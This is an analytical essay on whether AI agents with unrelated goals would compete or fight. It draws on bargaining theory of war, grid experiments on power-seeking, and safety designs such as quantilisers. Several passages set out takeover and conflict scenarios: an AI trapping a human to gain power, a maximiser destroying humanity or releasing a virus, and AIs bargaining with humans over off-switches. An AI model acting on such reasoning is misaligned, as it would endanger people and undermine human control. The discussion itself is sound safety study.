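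Even agents that share a goal can get in each other's way. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. Together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Mistrust could have a similar effect. If two agents want the same house built but neither can see how the other works, each might stockpile materials and guard itself in case the other botches the job, and they could end up fighting over the materials.

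Agents that share a goal can solve many such problems by communicating. One agent can announce what it will do and the others can plan around it, because none of them gains by lying. A bottle-cap collector might gain a great deal by lying to a stamp collector about its plans, so the stamp collector has less reason to trust what it announces.

### Paper, metal and energy

Stamps need paper and caps need metal, so whether the collectors conflict depends on what else both products need. Suppose a stamp takes one unit of paper and one of energy, a cap takes one unit of metal and one of energy, and the world contains 100 units of paper and 100 of metal.

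With 200 units of energy, the collectors can make 100 stamps and 100 caps. Neither could do better alone, so they have no conflict. With 100 units, they can make at most 100 objects in total, however much paper and metal they have, as in the original example. With 150 units, each collector can make 50 of its objects without reducing how many the other can make, because the other can use at most 100 units. They compete only for the remaining 50 units.

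Two unrelated goals conflict if both require even one resource and there isn't enough of it for both. Space is one example, since a warehouse full of stamps has no room for bottle caps.

The peace at 200 units of energy is fragile because it also depends on the shortage of paper. The stamp collector leaves half the energy alone only because it has no paper left to print on. If it learned to print stamps on metal foil, it would want the rest of the energy, and the metal too. Better technology can therefore worsen a clash between unrelated goals by letting both agents use an ingredient that only one could use before. Bostrom's forecast that mature technology could make matter and free energy useful for almost any goal describes the extreme case, in which anything useful to one collector is also useful to the other.

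### Why plenty only postpones the clash

If most of the world is unclaimed, two collectors can grow for some time without touching each other's property. Suppose the world contains 100 units, and each collector starts with 1 and doubles its holdings every year. After four years they have 16 each, and 68 units are still free. After five years they have 32 each. To double again in the sixth year, they would need another 64 units between them, but only 36 are left.

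*Scarcity, Conflict, Desire* (1988), a Harvard dissertation, argues that one person can gain power without another losing it. If power means the ability to carry out one's intentions, rather than control over other people, then everyone's power could in principle increase at once. Both collectors gain power in this sense during the first five years, as the number of objects each can make rises from one to 32. In the sixth year, they cannot both double that number again.

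A larger world delays this only a little. If the world had 100 million units instead of 100, the collectors could double 25 times and would run short on the 26th, 20 years later than in the smaller world. Slower growth would give them more time, and collectors too far apart to ever reach each other would never clash. But if they can reach each other and neither goal has a limit, they will eventually use up any finite supply.

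A collector that plans ahead also has a reason to care about its rival long before the shortage, because the early years largely decide who holds what at the end. Suppose the stamp collector has a head start of one year, so that it holds 2 units when the bottle-cap collector holds 1. Five years later they hold 64 and 32, which leaves only 4 units unclaimed. The stamp collector has twice as much as its rival because it was one unit ahead when 97 were still free.

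The journalist Andréa Morris thinks that people who expect zero-sum competition from AI are projecting human biology onto it, since humans have to consume other living things for energy (*Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, 2025). That may explain why we so readily expect competition, but the arithmetic above depends only on two unlimited goals, a common ingredient and a finite supply.

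### Two agents on a grid

In the 100-unit world, we know exactly what each agent wants. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022) uses computer experiments to study how two agents affect each other on average, over many possible goals. It extends Turner and colleagues' definition of power from one agent to two, called the human and the AI.

The agents move around a grid. At each step, both can move to a neighbouring cell or stay put. In the smallest experiment the grid has 3 × 3 cells, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 possible arrangements of the two agents. A goal consists of a random reward between 0 and 1 for each arrangement. The experiment then goes through these steps:

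1. Draw a goal for the human and a goal for the AI.
2. Work out the human's best policy while the AI moves at random, as if nobody had built a real AI yet.
3. Freeze that policy and work out the AI's best policy against it.
4. Let both agents follow their policies, and record how much reward each can expect from every arrangement.
5. Repeat with many pairs of goals and take the average.

An agent's power in an arrangement is the future reward it can expect from there, averaged over all these goals. The formula is the same as for a single agent, except that it replaces the best possible reward with the reward the agent gets when both agents follow their policies. Freezing the human's policy reflects the assumption that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than the human that the human would hardly seem to change. It also avoids an ambiguity, because if both agents adapted to each other,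 there could be several stable pairs of policies, and the definition wouldn't specify which to use.

Harris and Suo then correlated the two agents' power across all the arrangements. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rise and fall together in exact proportion, and a negative correlation means arrangements that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

When both agents always had the same goal, the correlation had to be exactly 1, because they received the same rewards at the same time. The human had more power when the AI stood in the centre of the grid, where the AI had more moves available. The human even had slightly more power with itself in a corner and the AI in the centre than with their positions reversed. This makes sense because the AI's policy takes account of the human's, so the AI could make better use of freedom of movement for their common goal.

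When the goals were independent, the correlation fell to about −0.5. The human now had the most power when it stood in the centre and the AI was stuck in a corner. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default" because the positions that helped one agent tended to harm the other, even though their terminal goals were uncorrelated.

They also tried mixtures, in which the agents had identical goals with some probability and independent goals otherwise. The correlation between the agents' power reached zero only when the correlation between their goals was about 0.2, so on this grid, goals had to be somewhat similar just to cancel out the competition. The figure of 0.2 depends on this way of mixing goals, so we can't infer much from it about other settings. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* reports a proof for one extreme, that power is scarce in constant-sum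 games, and a partial result for the other, that power isn't scarce when all players receive the same payoff. For goals in between, it only hypothesizes that scarcity depends on how well aligned the players are.

The larger experiment took place in a maze of 31 cells. Here Harris and Suo varied how much the agents cared about the future. For the short-sighted agents, a reward one step later counted for a tenth as much, and for the far-sighted agents it counted for 99 per cent as much. They also compared agents that could pass through each other with agents that could not occupy the same cell. All the goals were independent, and the correlations between the two agents' power were as follows:

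| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The agents still competed on the larger grid, where all four correlations are negative. Preventing them from sharing a cell had opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents. Short-sighted agents both lose options when they stand next to each other, so both do better by keeping apart, and this shared interest makes the correlation less negative. The far-sighted AI could exploit the same rule. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner, and an agent standing at the entrance can trap the other one inside. The AI had the most power when the human was in the corridor and the AI was close enough to block the way out. Evidence of this option appeared quite suddenly as Harris and Suo made the agents more far-sighted,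 which they say surprised them.

A negative correlation can arise even when the AI gains little by restricting the human. In the experiments without physical contact, the human benefited when the AI was in a corner, but the AI's power hardly depended on where the human was, because the AI could exploit the human's fixed policy from almost anywhere. In the corridor, however, the AI's power rises when it can confine the human, which makes this the clearest case in these experiments of an agent gaining from another's loss of freedom.

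### Is the competition built in?

One can object that Harris and Suo's agents compete because of how the experiment distributes rewards. It assigns each reward to a combination of both agents' positions rather than to a single cell, so when either the AI or the human takes a step, the rewards for the other's possible moves change. Harris and Suo explain this in a footnote, and it greatly affects how their results apply to the collectors.

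If each agent's reward depended only on the cell it was standing in, and the agents could pass through each other, neither the AI nor the human could affect what the other was able to get. Each agent's power would depend only on its own position, and the correlation over the 81 arrangements of the small grid would be zero. The −0.5 therefore comes from the rule that makes each agent's reward depend on where the other stands. The goals are statistically independent, but they aren't unrelated in the way that stamps and caps are, because each agent cares what the other does and can benefit from holding the other still in a corridor.

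The ban on sharing a cell comes closer to the collectors' situation, because neither agent can use a cell the other occupies. A better test would keep that ban and reward each agent only for its own position, so that any competition would come from the shortage of space.

The human's frozen policy is another reason for caution. It was the best response to an AI that moved at random, so the human keeps playing as if it had no capable rival, whereas a second collector of equal ability would adapt. Harris and Suo describe their evidence as anecdotal examples, far short of a systematic study, and say it would be good news if the effect turned out not to be robust.

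The experiments still have value despite this objection, because the world of 100 units has competition built in too. The conflict there comes entirely from the rule that s + c can't exceed 100, and it disappeared when there was enough energy for both collectors. Any claim that unrelated goals conflict must therefore specify the surroundings. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* that the alignment of interacting AI systems depends heavily on their social environment, which may be collaborative, cooperative or competitive. For two unlimited collectors, the relevant fact is that energy and space are finite, which is a much safer assumption than any particular way of handing out rewards on a grid.

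### Do instrumental goals make agents considerate?

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2025 that instrumental goals are friendlier than terminal ones. Their example is someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, the baker doesn't care if the oven melts or the leftover eggs get smashed. But the baker is out of cocoa powder, so getting some becomes an instrumental goal. Smashing the eggs in the rush to the shop would be foolish, because the cake needs eggs too. The goal of getting cocoa therefore has unstated limits, which rule out getting it in ways that make the other steps harder.

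Working in a restaurant gives a chef more reasons for restraint. A chef who cares only about the restaurant's long-term success doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so she avoids wasting ingredients or breaking tools that a future dish might need. She also puts the eggs back where the other chefs can find them. Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for almost every task. A chef whose terminal goal was a single cake might take them all, but one who wants the restaurant to succeed leaves them for whoever needs them, and might wipe down a counter for a colleague.

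Wentworth and Lorell extend the idea beyond the restaurant, arguing that if most agents need the same few things, an agent that avoided interfering with anyone's access to them would mostly stay out of everyone's way, whatever the others wanted. They suggest building an AI with no terminal goal, whose highest goals would be instrumental and pursued with this consideration for others. They say such an AI would also behave predictably and let others see what it was doing.

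The chefs are considerate because they all want the restaurant to succeed. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that such a chef might be perfectly willing to harm a taxi driver in another city. The bottle-cap collector is in the taxi driver's position. To see how much protection it gets, suppose 20 of the 100 units form a power station that both collectors use, and another 5 form the bottle-cap collector's press.

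The stamp collector won't wreck the power station while it still needs electricity, which happens to benefit the bottle-cap collector too. But it could cut the cable to the bottle-cap collector's press without harming the station, and that would leave more electricity for printing stamps. It could also turn the press itself into 5 stamps. If the stamp collector isn't sure what tools it will need, it may prefer to keep the press intact, but it can lock the press in its own workshop. By Wentworth and Lorell's argument, it has a reason to preserve useful things, but not to leave them in its rival's hands unless it expects something in return.

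Even the power station is safe only while the stamp collector still needs it for further work. When the collector has gathered all it can and starts its last round of printing, the station becomes material for up to 20 more stamps. A collector with a distant deadline, or none, would keep the station running for much longer.

The chefs' openness doesn't carry over to rivals either. A chef says where the eggs are because a colleague who finds them quickly helps the restaurant. A stamp collector that reveals where it stores its paper helps a competitor, so it may do better to hide it. Almost everyone in a kitchen needs plates and counter space, so a considerate agent can easily tell what to leave alone, but two rival restaurants sharing the kitchen would fight over those same things.

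Wentworth and Lorell's proposed AI might leave the press and its electricity supply alone, since it would treat access to resources as worth protecting for everyone. But such an agent would no longer be a stamp collector. Their proposal concerns what people could build, and they leave open how to specify such a goal precisely. The agent would also need a rule for when there aren't enough resources for everyone. In the sixth year of the growth example, two agents can each use 32 more units but only 36 remain, so an agent that wants to avoid getting in anyone's way still has to decide which of them gets less than it could use.

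## When two collectors would fight and when they would divide the resources

A fight is one way to settle which collector gets less than it could use. Suppose the stamp collector would win a fight with probability 0.6, and fighting would destroy 20 of the 100 units, whoever won. The winner takes the other 80 and the loser gets nothing. Both collectors have linear goals, which means that each further stamp or cap is worth as much as the first, so the value of a fight is the average number of objects it yields:

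- stamp collector: 0.6 × 80 = 48 stamps
- bottle-cap collector: 0.4 × 80 = 32 caps

The two collectors could make 100 objects in total without fighting, but they expect to make only 80 if they fight. The stamp collector expects 48 of those, so it prefers any division that gives it more than 48. The bottle-cap collector expects the other 32, so it prefers any division that gives the stamp collector less than 68. Both would therefore rather divide the resources than fight if the stamp collector's share is between 48 and 68.

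```
Stamp collector's share of the 100 units

0 ------------- 48 =========== 68 ------------- 100
  stamp collector   both prefer    bottle-cap collector
  prefers to fight   to divide     prefers to fight
```

Political scientists call the middle stretch the bargaining range. James Fearon used it in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) to argue that even when both sides expect to gain more from war than it costs, there should be some division they both prefer, because fighting uses up things they could have shared. He therefore criticised the common view that such expectations are enough to explain war. An explanation of war between rational opponents also has to show what kept them from finding such a division or sticking to it.

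### The general formula

Let p be the stamp collector's chance of winning, d the fraction of the world that fighting destroys, and x the fraction the stamp collector gets in a deal. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), values a fight at p(1 − d) for one side and (1 − p)(1 − d) for the other. Both therefore prefer a deal whenever

p(1 − d) < x < p(1 − d) + d

The width of the range is d, the amount fighting would destroy. If fighting destroyed only one unit, the range would run from 59.4 to 60.4, and if it destroyed nothing, there would be no range. Fearon gives each side its own loss from fighting, c_A and c_B, and gets a range from p − c_A to p + c_B. In the example these losses are 0.12 and 0.08, so the range again runs from 0.48 to 0.68.

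The result assumes that there is a true probability that one side would win, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that they can divide the prize finely. Linear collectors meet the second condition because they are indifferent between 50 units and an even chance of 100 or nothing. Goals with diminishing returns would widen the range of divisions that both sides would accept.

The formula doesn't determine which division they choose. The stamp collector will demand almost 68 units if it can make a single final offer, but will be offered barely more than 48 if the bottle-cap collector can make one instead. A collector that starts with most of the resources may still do better to give some up than to fight. For example, if the bottle-cap collector starts with 90 units and the stamp collector with 10, the bottle-cap collector does better to hand over 38 units and keep 52 than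 to fight for an expected 32. Powell points out that this holds however large the concession has to be, as long as fighting uses up resources and both sides know all the relevant facts.

### Panasenco's two machines

Panasenco makes much the same argument informally. His paperclip maximiser and stamp collector compete for a galaxy, and a fight would destroy one or both of them. With even odds and linear goals, any chance that both are destroyed makes sharing the better choice. A 20 per cent chance of mutual destruction would have the same effect as the 20 lost units. If the two were otherwise evenly matched, each would expect 40 units from a fight, and they could agree on any share between 40 and 60.

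If the paperclip maximiser would win a fight with probability 0.8, Panasenco suggests that the two machines could divide the galaxy 80 to 20. Suppose again that fighting destroys a fifth of everything. The stronger machine then expects 64 percent of the galaxy from a fight and accepts nothing less. This rules out an even split, because such machines agree to peace based on their strength and not on fairness.

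Panasenco also thinks that a machine unsure of its opponent's abilities might prudently overestimate them, and so lean towards cooperation. But a maximiser with a linear goal acts on its best estimate, because deliberately assuming a stronger opponent would lead it to accept worse deals than it could get. More convincingly, he argues that the bargain could fail if the weaker machine doesn't believe it is weaker, or if it is growing stronger.

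### When both expect to win

Suppose the stamp collector believes it has a 0.8 chance of winning, while the bottle-cap collector believes its own chance is 0.5. At least one of them must be wrong, since their chances can't add up to more than 1. The stamp collector demands at least 0.8 × 80 = 64 units, and the bottle-cap collector demands at least 0.5 × 80 = 40. Together they demand at least 104 units, but there are only 100, so each prefers fighting to any division the other would accept.

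A little optimism doesn't rule out a deal. If the stamp collector put its chance of winning at 0.7 instead, the two collectors would demand at least 56 and 40 units, which leaves 4 to bargain over. When a fight would destroy 20 of the 100 units, no split satisfies both collectors only if their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1.25.

It is harder to explain how two rational agents could disagree so much. Fearon draws on the game theorist John Harsanyi, who argued that rational agents with the same information should reach the same probabilities. A lasting disagreement therefore requires private information, such as a hidden weapon or a secret plan. Even private information isn't enough, because each side knows the other has secrets too, so each should distrust its own estimate. Both would gain by pooling what they know, agreeing on the odds and dividing the prize accordingly.

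They often can't, because each also wants a good deal, and a collector that seems stronger gets a better one. A weak collector has as much reason to claim strength as a strong one, so the other collector learns nothing from the claim. Revealing a secret may also make it less valuable. Fearon's example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff estimated an even chance if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. The Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had told them this, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

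A fight can also start when both agree on the odds but one doesn't know how much the other would lose. Suppose both know that the stamp collector would win with probability 0.6. The bottle-cap collector's machinery may be fragile, in which case it could save only 40 units if it won, and a fight would be worth 16 to it instead of 32. The stamp collector thinks this 75 per cent likely and can make one final offer. If it leaves its rival 32 units, it gets 68 for certain. If it leaves 16, it gets 84 from a fragile rival but has to fight a sturdy one, and its average is

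0.75 × 84 + 0.25 × 48 = 75

The stamp collector makes the greedier offer and accepts a one-in-four chance of a fight. Its rival can't prevent this by saying that its own machinery is sturdy, because it would say the same if the machinery were fragile. Fearon proves that in a model of this kind, announcements that carry no penalty, even when false, leave the risk of war unchanged. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

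A signal is more convincing if sending it takes more resources than a weak agent could spare, as building weapons or mobilising troops might. Such signals don't remove the danger of war, since mobilisation can itself cause one.

### When the rival is growing stronger

Now suppose the collectors know everything about each other. They agree that the stamp collector would win a fight today with probability 0.6, but that the bottle-cap collector is building better machines and would win a later fight with probability 0.9. A later fight would be worth 0.9 × 80 = 72 units to the bottle-cap collector, so the stamp collector can expect at most 28 units if it waits. It expects 0.6 × 80 = 48 units from fighting now, so it attacks.

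The bottle-cap collector would much rather avoid this, because it expects only 32 from a fight today. It could promise the stamp collector half the world for ever, and if the promise held, both would be better off. But once its chance of winning reaches 0.9, it can expect 72 from fighting, so it has reason to break its word. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but one will later have reason to break it.

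As Fearon stresses, a declining power attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown. The stamp collector could therefore have reason to attack even if it didn't expect its rival to attack later. In this example, the two collectors fight even though each knows exactly what the other wants.

A small shift in power wouldn't have this effect. If the rival's chance rose from 0.4 to 0.6, the stamp collector could still hope for as much as 52 later, which is more than the 48 it expects from fighting now. Fighting now becomes the better choice only if the rival's chance would rise above 0.65. Powell shows more generally that, if agents care enough about the future, the declining side attacks when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rival's chance of winning. With d = 0.2, Δ must be more than 0.25.

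The growing side can sometimes prevent a war by conceding resources early. A set of lecture slides, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications* (2023), describes a version with two rounds of bargaining that count equally, in which a war in the first round settles both. If the growing side's chance of winning is p₁ in the first round and p₂ in the second, it can take at most 2p₁ − p₂ of the first round's prize without provoking an attack. A bottle-cap collector whose chance will rise from 0.4 to 0.7 can keep the peace by taking only 10 of the first round's 100 units. If its chance will rise to 0.9, the formula gives −10 units, so even giving up all 100 isn't enough. In Powell's model, bargaining goes on indefinitely, so conceding one round makes up for less of what follows, and a rise to 0.7 is already too large for such a concession to prevent war.

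Both models assume there is something new to divide in every round. If the stamp collector could turn its 50 units into stamps today and put them permanently out of its rival's reach, the later shift would matter much less. The bottle-cap collector could also limit its own growth to avoid being attacked. Fearon reads the old diplomatic practice of "compensation" in this way. States that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too.

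### Striking first and giving up a power station

A commitment problem can arise even if neither side is growing. Suppose the stamp collector wins with probability 0.8 if it attacks first but only 0.4 if its rival does. Attacking first would then give the stamp collector an expected 0.8 × 80 = 64 units, and attacking first would give its rival an expected 0.6 × 80 = 48. A division that kept both from attacking would have to give them 112 units in total, more than there are to divide. The arithmetic is similar to that of the two optimists, but here neither collector is mistaken about how well it would do by attacking first.

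Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight face to face, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of later retaliation doesn't restrain them, because the victim would be dead. He doubts that advantages this large explain many wars, since the great powers of 1914 had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range of deals both sides would accept and make other problems harder to solve. If the stamp collector's chance of winning were 0.7 when it attacked first and 0.5 when it didn't, it would demand 56 units and the bottle-cap collector would demand 40, leaving only 4 units to bargain over.

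Sometimes the disputed resource would make its new owner more likely to win a fight. Suppose the stamp collector holds 80 units, and the bottle-cap collector holds 20 but expects 32 from fighting. The stamp collector could offer a power station worth 20 units, but control of the station would raise the bottle-cap collector's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.7. The bottle-cap collector could then demand 56 units, leaving the stamp collector at most 44. The stamp collector expects 48 from fighting now, so it refuses to hand the station over. Similarly, Finland's leaders were reluctant in 1939 to give Stalin the tiny islands he demanded in the Gulf of Finland, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more.

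This matters for the collectors because almost any resource can be turned into strength. However, Fearon finds that such a dispute leads to war only if the smallest possible concession causes a jump in the odds of winning. If the stamp collector can hand over energy a little at a time, each transfer shifts those odds only slightly, and the two collectors can keep adjusting the division. The danger of war is greatest when an asset cannot be divided.

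### Prizes that cannot be divided

Suppose the whole value of the world lies in one reactor that only one collector can run. Then either the stamp collector gets 100 and its rival gets nothing, or the reverse. Neither outcome is between 48 and 68, so whichever collector would go without the reactor prefers to fight. The lecture slides list such indivisible goods as a separate cause of war.

A lottery seems to solve the problem. If the stamp collector gets the reactor with probability 0.6, it expects 60 and the bottle-cap collector expects 40, compared with 48 and 32 from a fight. Both would prefer the lottery to fighting at any probability between 0.48 and 0.68. Fearon notes that Mafia bosses have apparently avoided costly wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. The collector that owns the reactor could also compensate the other with goods, or they could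 take turns using it.

Powell concludes that indivisible prizes aren't a separate cause of war. A fight is already a lottery, but one that destroys part of the prize, so both sides should prefer a lottery with the same odds that destroys nothing. But if the bottle-cap collector loses the draw, it holds nothing and can still expect 32 from a fight, so it has reason to ignore the result. Powell compares this to a contract dispute in which arbitration saves both parties the cost of a trial, but only if the loser can't go to court afterwards.

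His argument seems right, and it makes indivisibility a minor problem for the collectors. Most of what they want is raw material, which they can divide down to the amount needed for a single stamp. For the rare exceptions, they need a way to make an agreement binding, as they do when one collector is growing.

### Goldstein on AI and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to humans and AI systems whose goals conflict with theirs. He considers systems that can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humanity. A far stronger system might have little to lose from a fight, so the model would be less informative about it. Goldstein grants that most conflicts between such parties should end in a deal, but he expects the conditions for a deal to be unusually weak.

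Goldstein thinks the two sides would find it hard to agree on the odds. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war. There is no record of earlier wars between humans and AI, the weapons might be new, and nobody can easily read an AI system's plans from its inner workings. He admits that the two sides might still agree, since the estimate may be equally hard for both. But he adds that they may analyse the same data differently, and that humans may refuse to believe an AI could win. In the 100-unit world, human leaders who were certain they would win would accept no less than 80 units. An AI that put its own chance above 0.25 would then rather fight.

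He also worries about shifts in power. More data and computing power have improved AI systems fairly predictably, but some abilities have appeared suddenly, and systems that help build their successors could speed up the process. Humans might doubt that any deal would survive such growth. The two sides would likely negotiate over an AI's right to improve itself and a switch for turning it off. Both are sources of power, so a compromise over either would change each side's strength in later bargaining.

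This second argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance, but it partly conflicts with the first. If test scores are a poor guide to who would win, then rising scores are also a poor guide to how fast the odds are shifting, and war becomes likely only when the odds shift quickly relative to the losses from fighting.

Goldstein's third concern is that a war, once begun, would be hard to limit. Human enemies often spare each other's cities or civilians because both sides have them to lose, but an AI might have neither. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both keep the war limited and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Neither side therefore has reason to break a limit that it expects the other to keep. Goldstein calls this a commitment problem, but it is closer to a failure to coordinate, and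 Fearon thinks communication should easily solve problems of this kind.

Goldstein's remedies therefore include better measurement of AI capabilities, a cap on their growth, and more trade, which would give both sides more to lose. Panasenco is more pessimistic. He allows that a paperclip maximiser might leave humanity the Sun if there were even one chance in 100 billion that humanity could destroy the maximiser, since the Sun is only one of over 100 billion stars in the galaxy. But commitment is again a problem. Humans can't guarantee that they won't build another superintelligent machine, so he thinks the maximiser would destroy them as soon as it could, perhaps with the stamp collector's help. His conclusion that coexistence is almost certainly impossible goes too far, because he doesn't consider whether the maximiser could watch humanity and stop it from building a rival while losing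 less than it would in a war.

Two collectors would face some, but not all, of the problems Goldstein describes. Collectors built alike might analyse evidence in the same way and understand each other's weaknesses, but either could still improve suddenly.

### What greater intelligence would change

Two brilliant machines could still fight, even though they would certainly see that fighting is wasteful. The collectors in most of the examples above see this too. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a 2022 series of essays by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, examines when AGIs (AI systems with broad abilities at or above human level) would fight. In one of the essays, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Jesse Clifton argues that being capable isn't enough to avoid fights that all sides regret.

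Intelligence would help most with mistakes in reasoning. If two generals study the same facts and both expect to win, at least one has misjudged the facts, and a better analyst would make that mistake less often. Avoiding such mistakes might prevent a good deal of conflict. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders facing a stubborn opponent lowered their estimate of their own chances of winning. He suggested that limited reasoning may therefore explain more disagreements about strength than secret information does.

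Secrets are a harder problem, because being intelligent doesn't tell a collector what its opponent has hidden, and it helps the opponent bluff. The collectors need a way to prove their claims without revealing their secrets, which Japan lacked in 1904. Clifton suggests that AGIs might make copies of themselves and let the copies inspect one another. The copies would report only what the bargain requires, such as the odds of victory, and not the secret weapon behind those odds.

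Being able to prove strength can sometimes be enough to prevent a fight, even if some agents choose not to prove anything. In the example of the fragile machinery, a sturdy bottle-cap collector would open its factory to inspection to get the better offer. The stamp collector could then infer that a rival that kept its factory closed was fragile. It would offer 32 units to the sturdy collector and 16 to the fragile one, and neither would fight. But Clifton warns that very complex agents might be unable to prove such facts about themselves. The only way to learn how willing they are to fight might be to run simulations of them that take a lot of computing power.

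Greater intelligence doesn't by itself solve commitment problems, and foresight can make them worse. A short-sighted stamp collector wouldn't notice that its rival's chance of winning was about to reach 0.9, so it would have no reason to attack. Learning more about an opponent can also make war more likely. Powell gives the example of Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. He adds that civil wars often continue for years after both sides have learned each other's strength, which is hard to explain by secrets alone.

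Very capable machines might be able to build devices that make their promises binding, but Clifton gives two reasons they might not do so in time. They may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can design trustworthy successors. And a machine that stops to make itself more transparent may fall behind a rival that doesn't.

Binding promises can also cause a fight. Suppose the stamp collector irrevocably commits itself to fight unless it gets at least 60 units, while its rival, without knowing this, commits itself to fight unless it gets at least 45. Each demand is reasonable alone, since the stamp collector would get 60 units under its own demand and 55 under its rival's, both between 48 and 68. But together the demands add up to 105 units, more than the 100 available, so the collectors have to fight even though they agree on the odds and keep every promise. Better reasoning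 might make each of them more cautious, but each still has to guess what the other will commit to. Clifton suggests adding a fallback, such as a promise to enter a second round of bargaining if the first demands are incompatible. He also notes that more credible commitments could encourage agents to make threats and carry them out.

All of this assumes the collectors care only about their own objects. Clifton adds that some preferences make agents more willing to fight, and that training could produce these preferences, for instance by rewarding AI systems for beating opponents rather than for doing well. Suppose the stamp collector disliked each cap half as much as it liked each stamp. It would then demand at least about 55 units instead of 48, because a fight would also reduce the number of caps. More intelligence would help the collector act on this dislike but wouldn't give it a reason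 to stop disliking caps.

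## Limited goals, diminishing returns and attitudes to risk

A collector can become easier to live with, without caring about its rival at all, if its appetite for stamps has a limit. Suppose each collector wants 30 objects and gains nothing from a thirty-first. The stamp collector's utility function is then

U(s, c) = min(s, 30)

which means the number of stamps or 30, whichever is smaller. The bottle-cap collector's is min(c, 30). Together they use 60 of the 100 units and leave 40 unused, so they have nothing to quarrel about.

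If each wanted 60 objects, there wouldn't be enough for both, but they would still gain less from fighting than linear collectors do. As before, the stamp collector wins a fight with probability 0.6, and the fight destroys 20 units. The winner holds 80 units but has a use for only 60, so fighting is worth 0.6 × 60 = 36 stamps to the stamp collector and 0.4 × 60 = 24 caps to the bottle-cap collector. Both prefer dividing the units to fighting if the stamp collector's share is between 36 and 76. With linear goals, the range was 48 to 68.

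### Would the device be satisfied with 170,000 stamps?

Hay's device, as designed, would not stop at the 170,000 stamps that his imagined reader suggests in the text on Lifeboat. But its owner could rewrite the line that counts stamps to cap the count at that number.

This helps less than one might expect, because the device's model deals in probabilities. Suppose it compares two plans:

- Bidding at auctions yields 170,000 stamps with probability 0.95 and 160,000 otherwise, an average of 169,500.
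- A computer virus that takes over printing firms yields 50 million stamps with probability 0.999 and none otherwise. The device counts only 170,000 of the 50 million, so the average is 0.999 × 170,000 = 169,830.

The device places no value on surplus stamps, but it releases the virus because that plan is less likely to produce too few.

The same thing can happen in the world of 100 units. Consider a maximiser that assigns utility 1 to having at least 30 stamps and 0 to having fewer. After printing 30, it can't be certain of success, since it may have miscounted or a fire may destroy some. Say it puts the chance of failure at 1 per cent, and every 10 units it devotes to recounts, guards and spare stamps cut that chance to a tenth. Using all 70 remaining units would bring the chance down to one in a billion. Each step raises its expected utility, and nothing in its utility function counts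 against using the units, so it uses all 100.

However, it wants those extra units only weakly, because all 70 together improve its chances by less than one percentage point. A fight that it wins with probability 0.6 would lower its chances from 99 per cent to about 60, so it will take unclaimed units but won't fight the bottle-cap collector for more. The danger is greater if the bottle-cap collector is itself the main threat to the stamps. If the stamp collector expected a 0.5 probability of losing them to an attack, it would do better to strike first. A limited goal removes gain as a reason to fight, but a collector may still fight to protect what it has.

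### Stopping at a good-enough plan

Designers could also change how the agent chooses. Economists use the word "satisficing" for accepting the first option that meets a standard instead of looking for the best one. A satisficing stamp collector might require a 95 per cent chance of 30 stamps. Printing 30 and stopping gives it a 99 per cent chance, so it accepts that plan and doesn't post guards to raise the chance further.

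But filling the world with stamps meets the standard too. The satisficer has no reason to prefer or reject the extreme plan, so its choice depends on the order in which it considers plans. If it begins with plans that need few steps and resources, it will probably reach "buy 30 stamps" first. If it works through sequences of packets in numerical order, it may come across the virus first. It might also accept a plan to build a maximiser to collect the stamps.

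One safeguard is an agent that imitates ordinary behaviour most of the time. AI safety researchers call one such design a quantiliser. It starts with the plans a person might try and how likely the person is to try each one. It ranks the plans by how many stamps it expects each to yield, then picks at random from the top tenth, keeping their relative probabilities. Discarding the other nine-tenths can't make any plan more than ten times as likely as before, so a plan that a person would try once in a million times comes up at most once in 100,000. The quantiliser collects fewer stamps than a maximiser, and its safety depends on the people it imitates. If one person in a hundred would release a virus, the quantiliser might do so one time in ten.

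Another safeguard is to penalise the agent for what it uses. If the maximiser loses 0.001 of utility for every unit beyond the first 30, the first 10 units of guards incur a penalty of 0.01 and add only 0.009 to its chance of success, so it stops at 30. The penalty must also cover units that other machines use on the agent's behalf, or the agent could avoid it by having them do the guarding.

### When each further unit is worth less

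A goal can also weaken gradually as an agent gets more of what it wants. Panasenco compares this to a person obsessed with money, who gets a bigger thrill from the first million dollars than from the second. To a machine like this, half a galaxy is worth much more than half the value of a whole one, so it would rather take a guaranteed half than fight for the whole at even odds.

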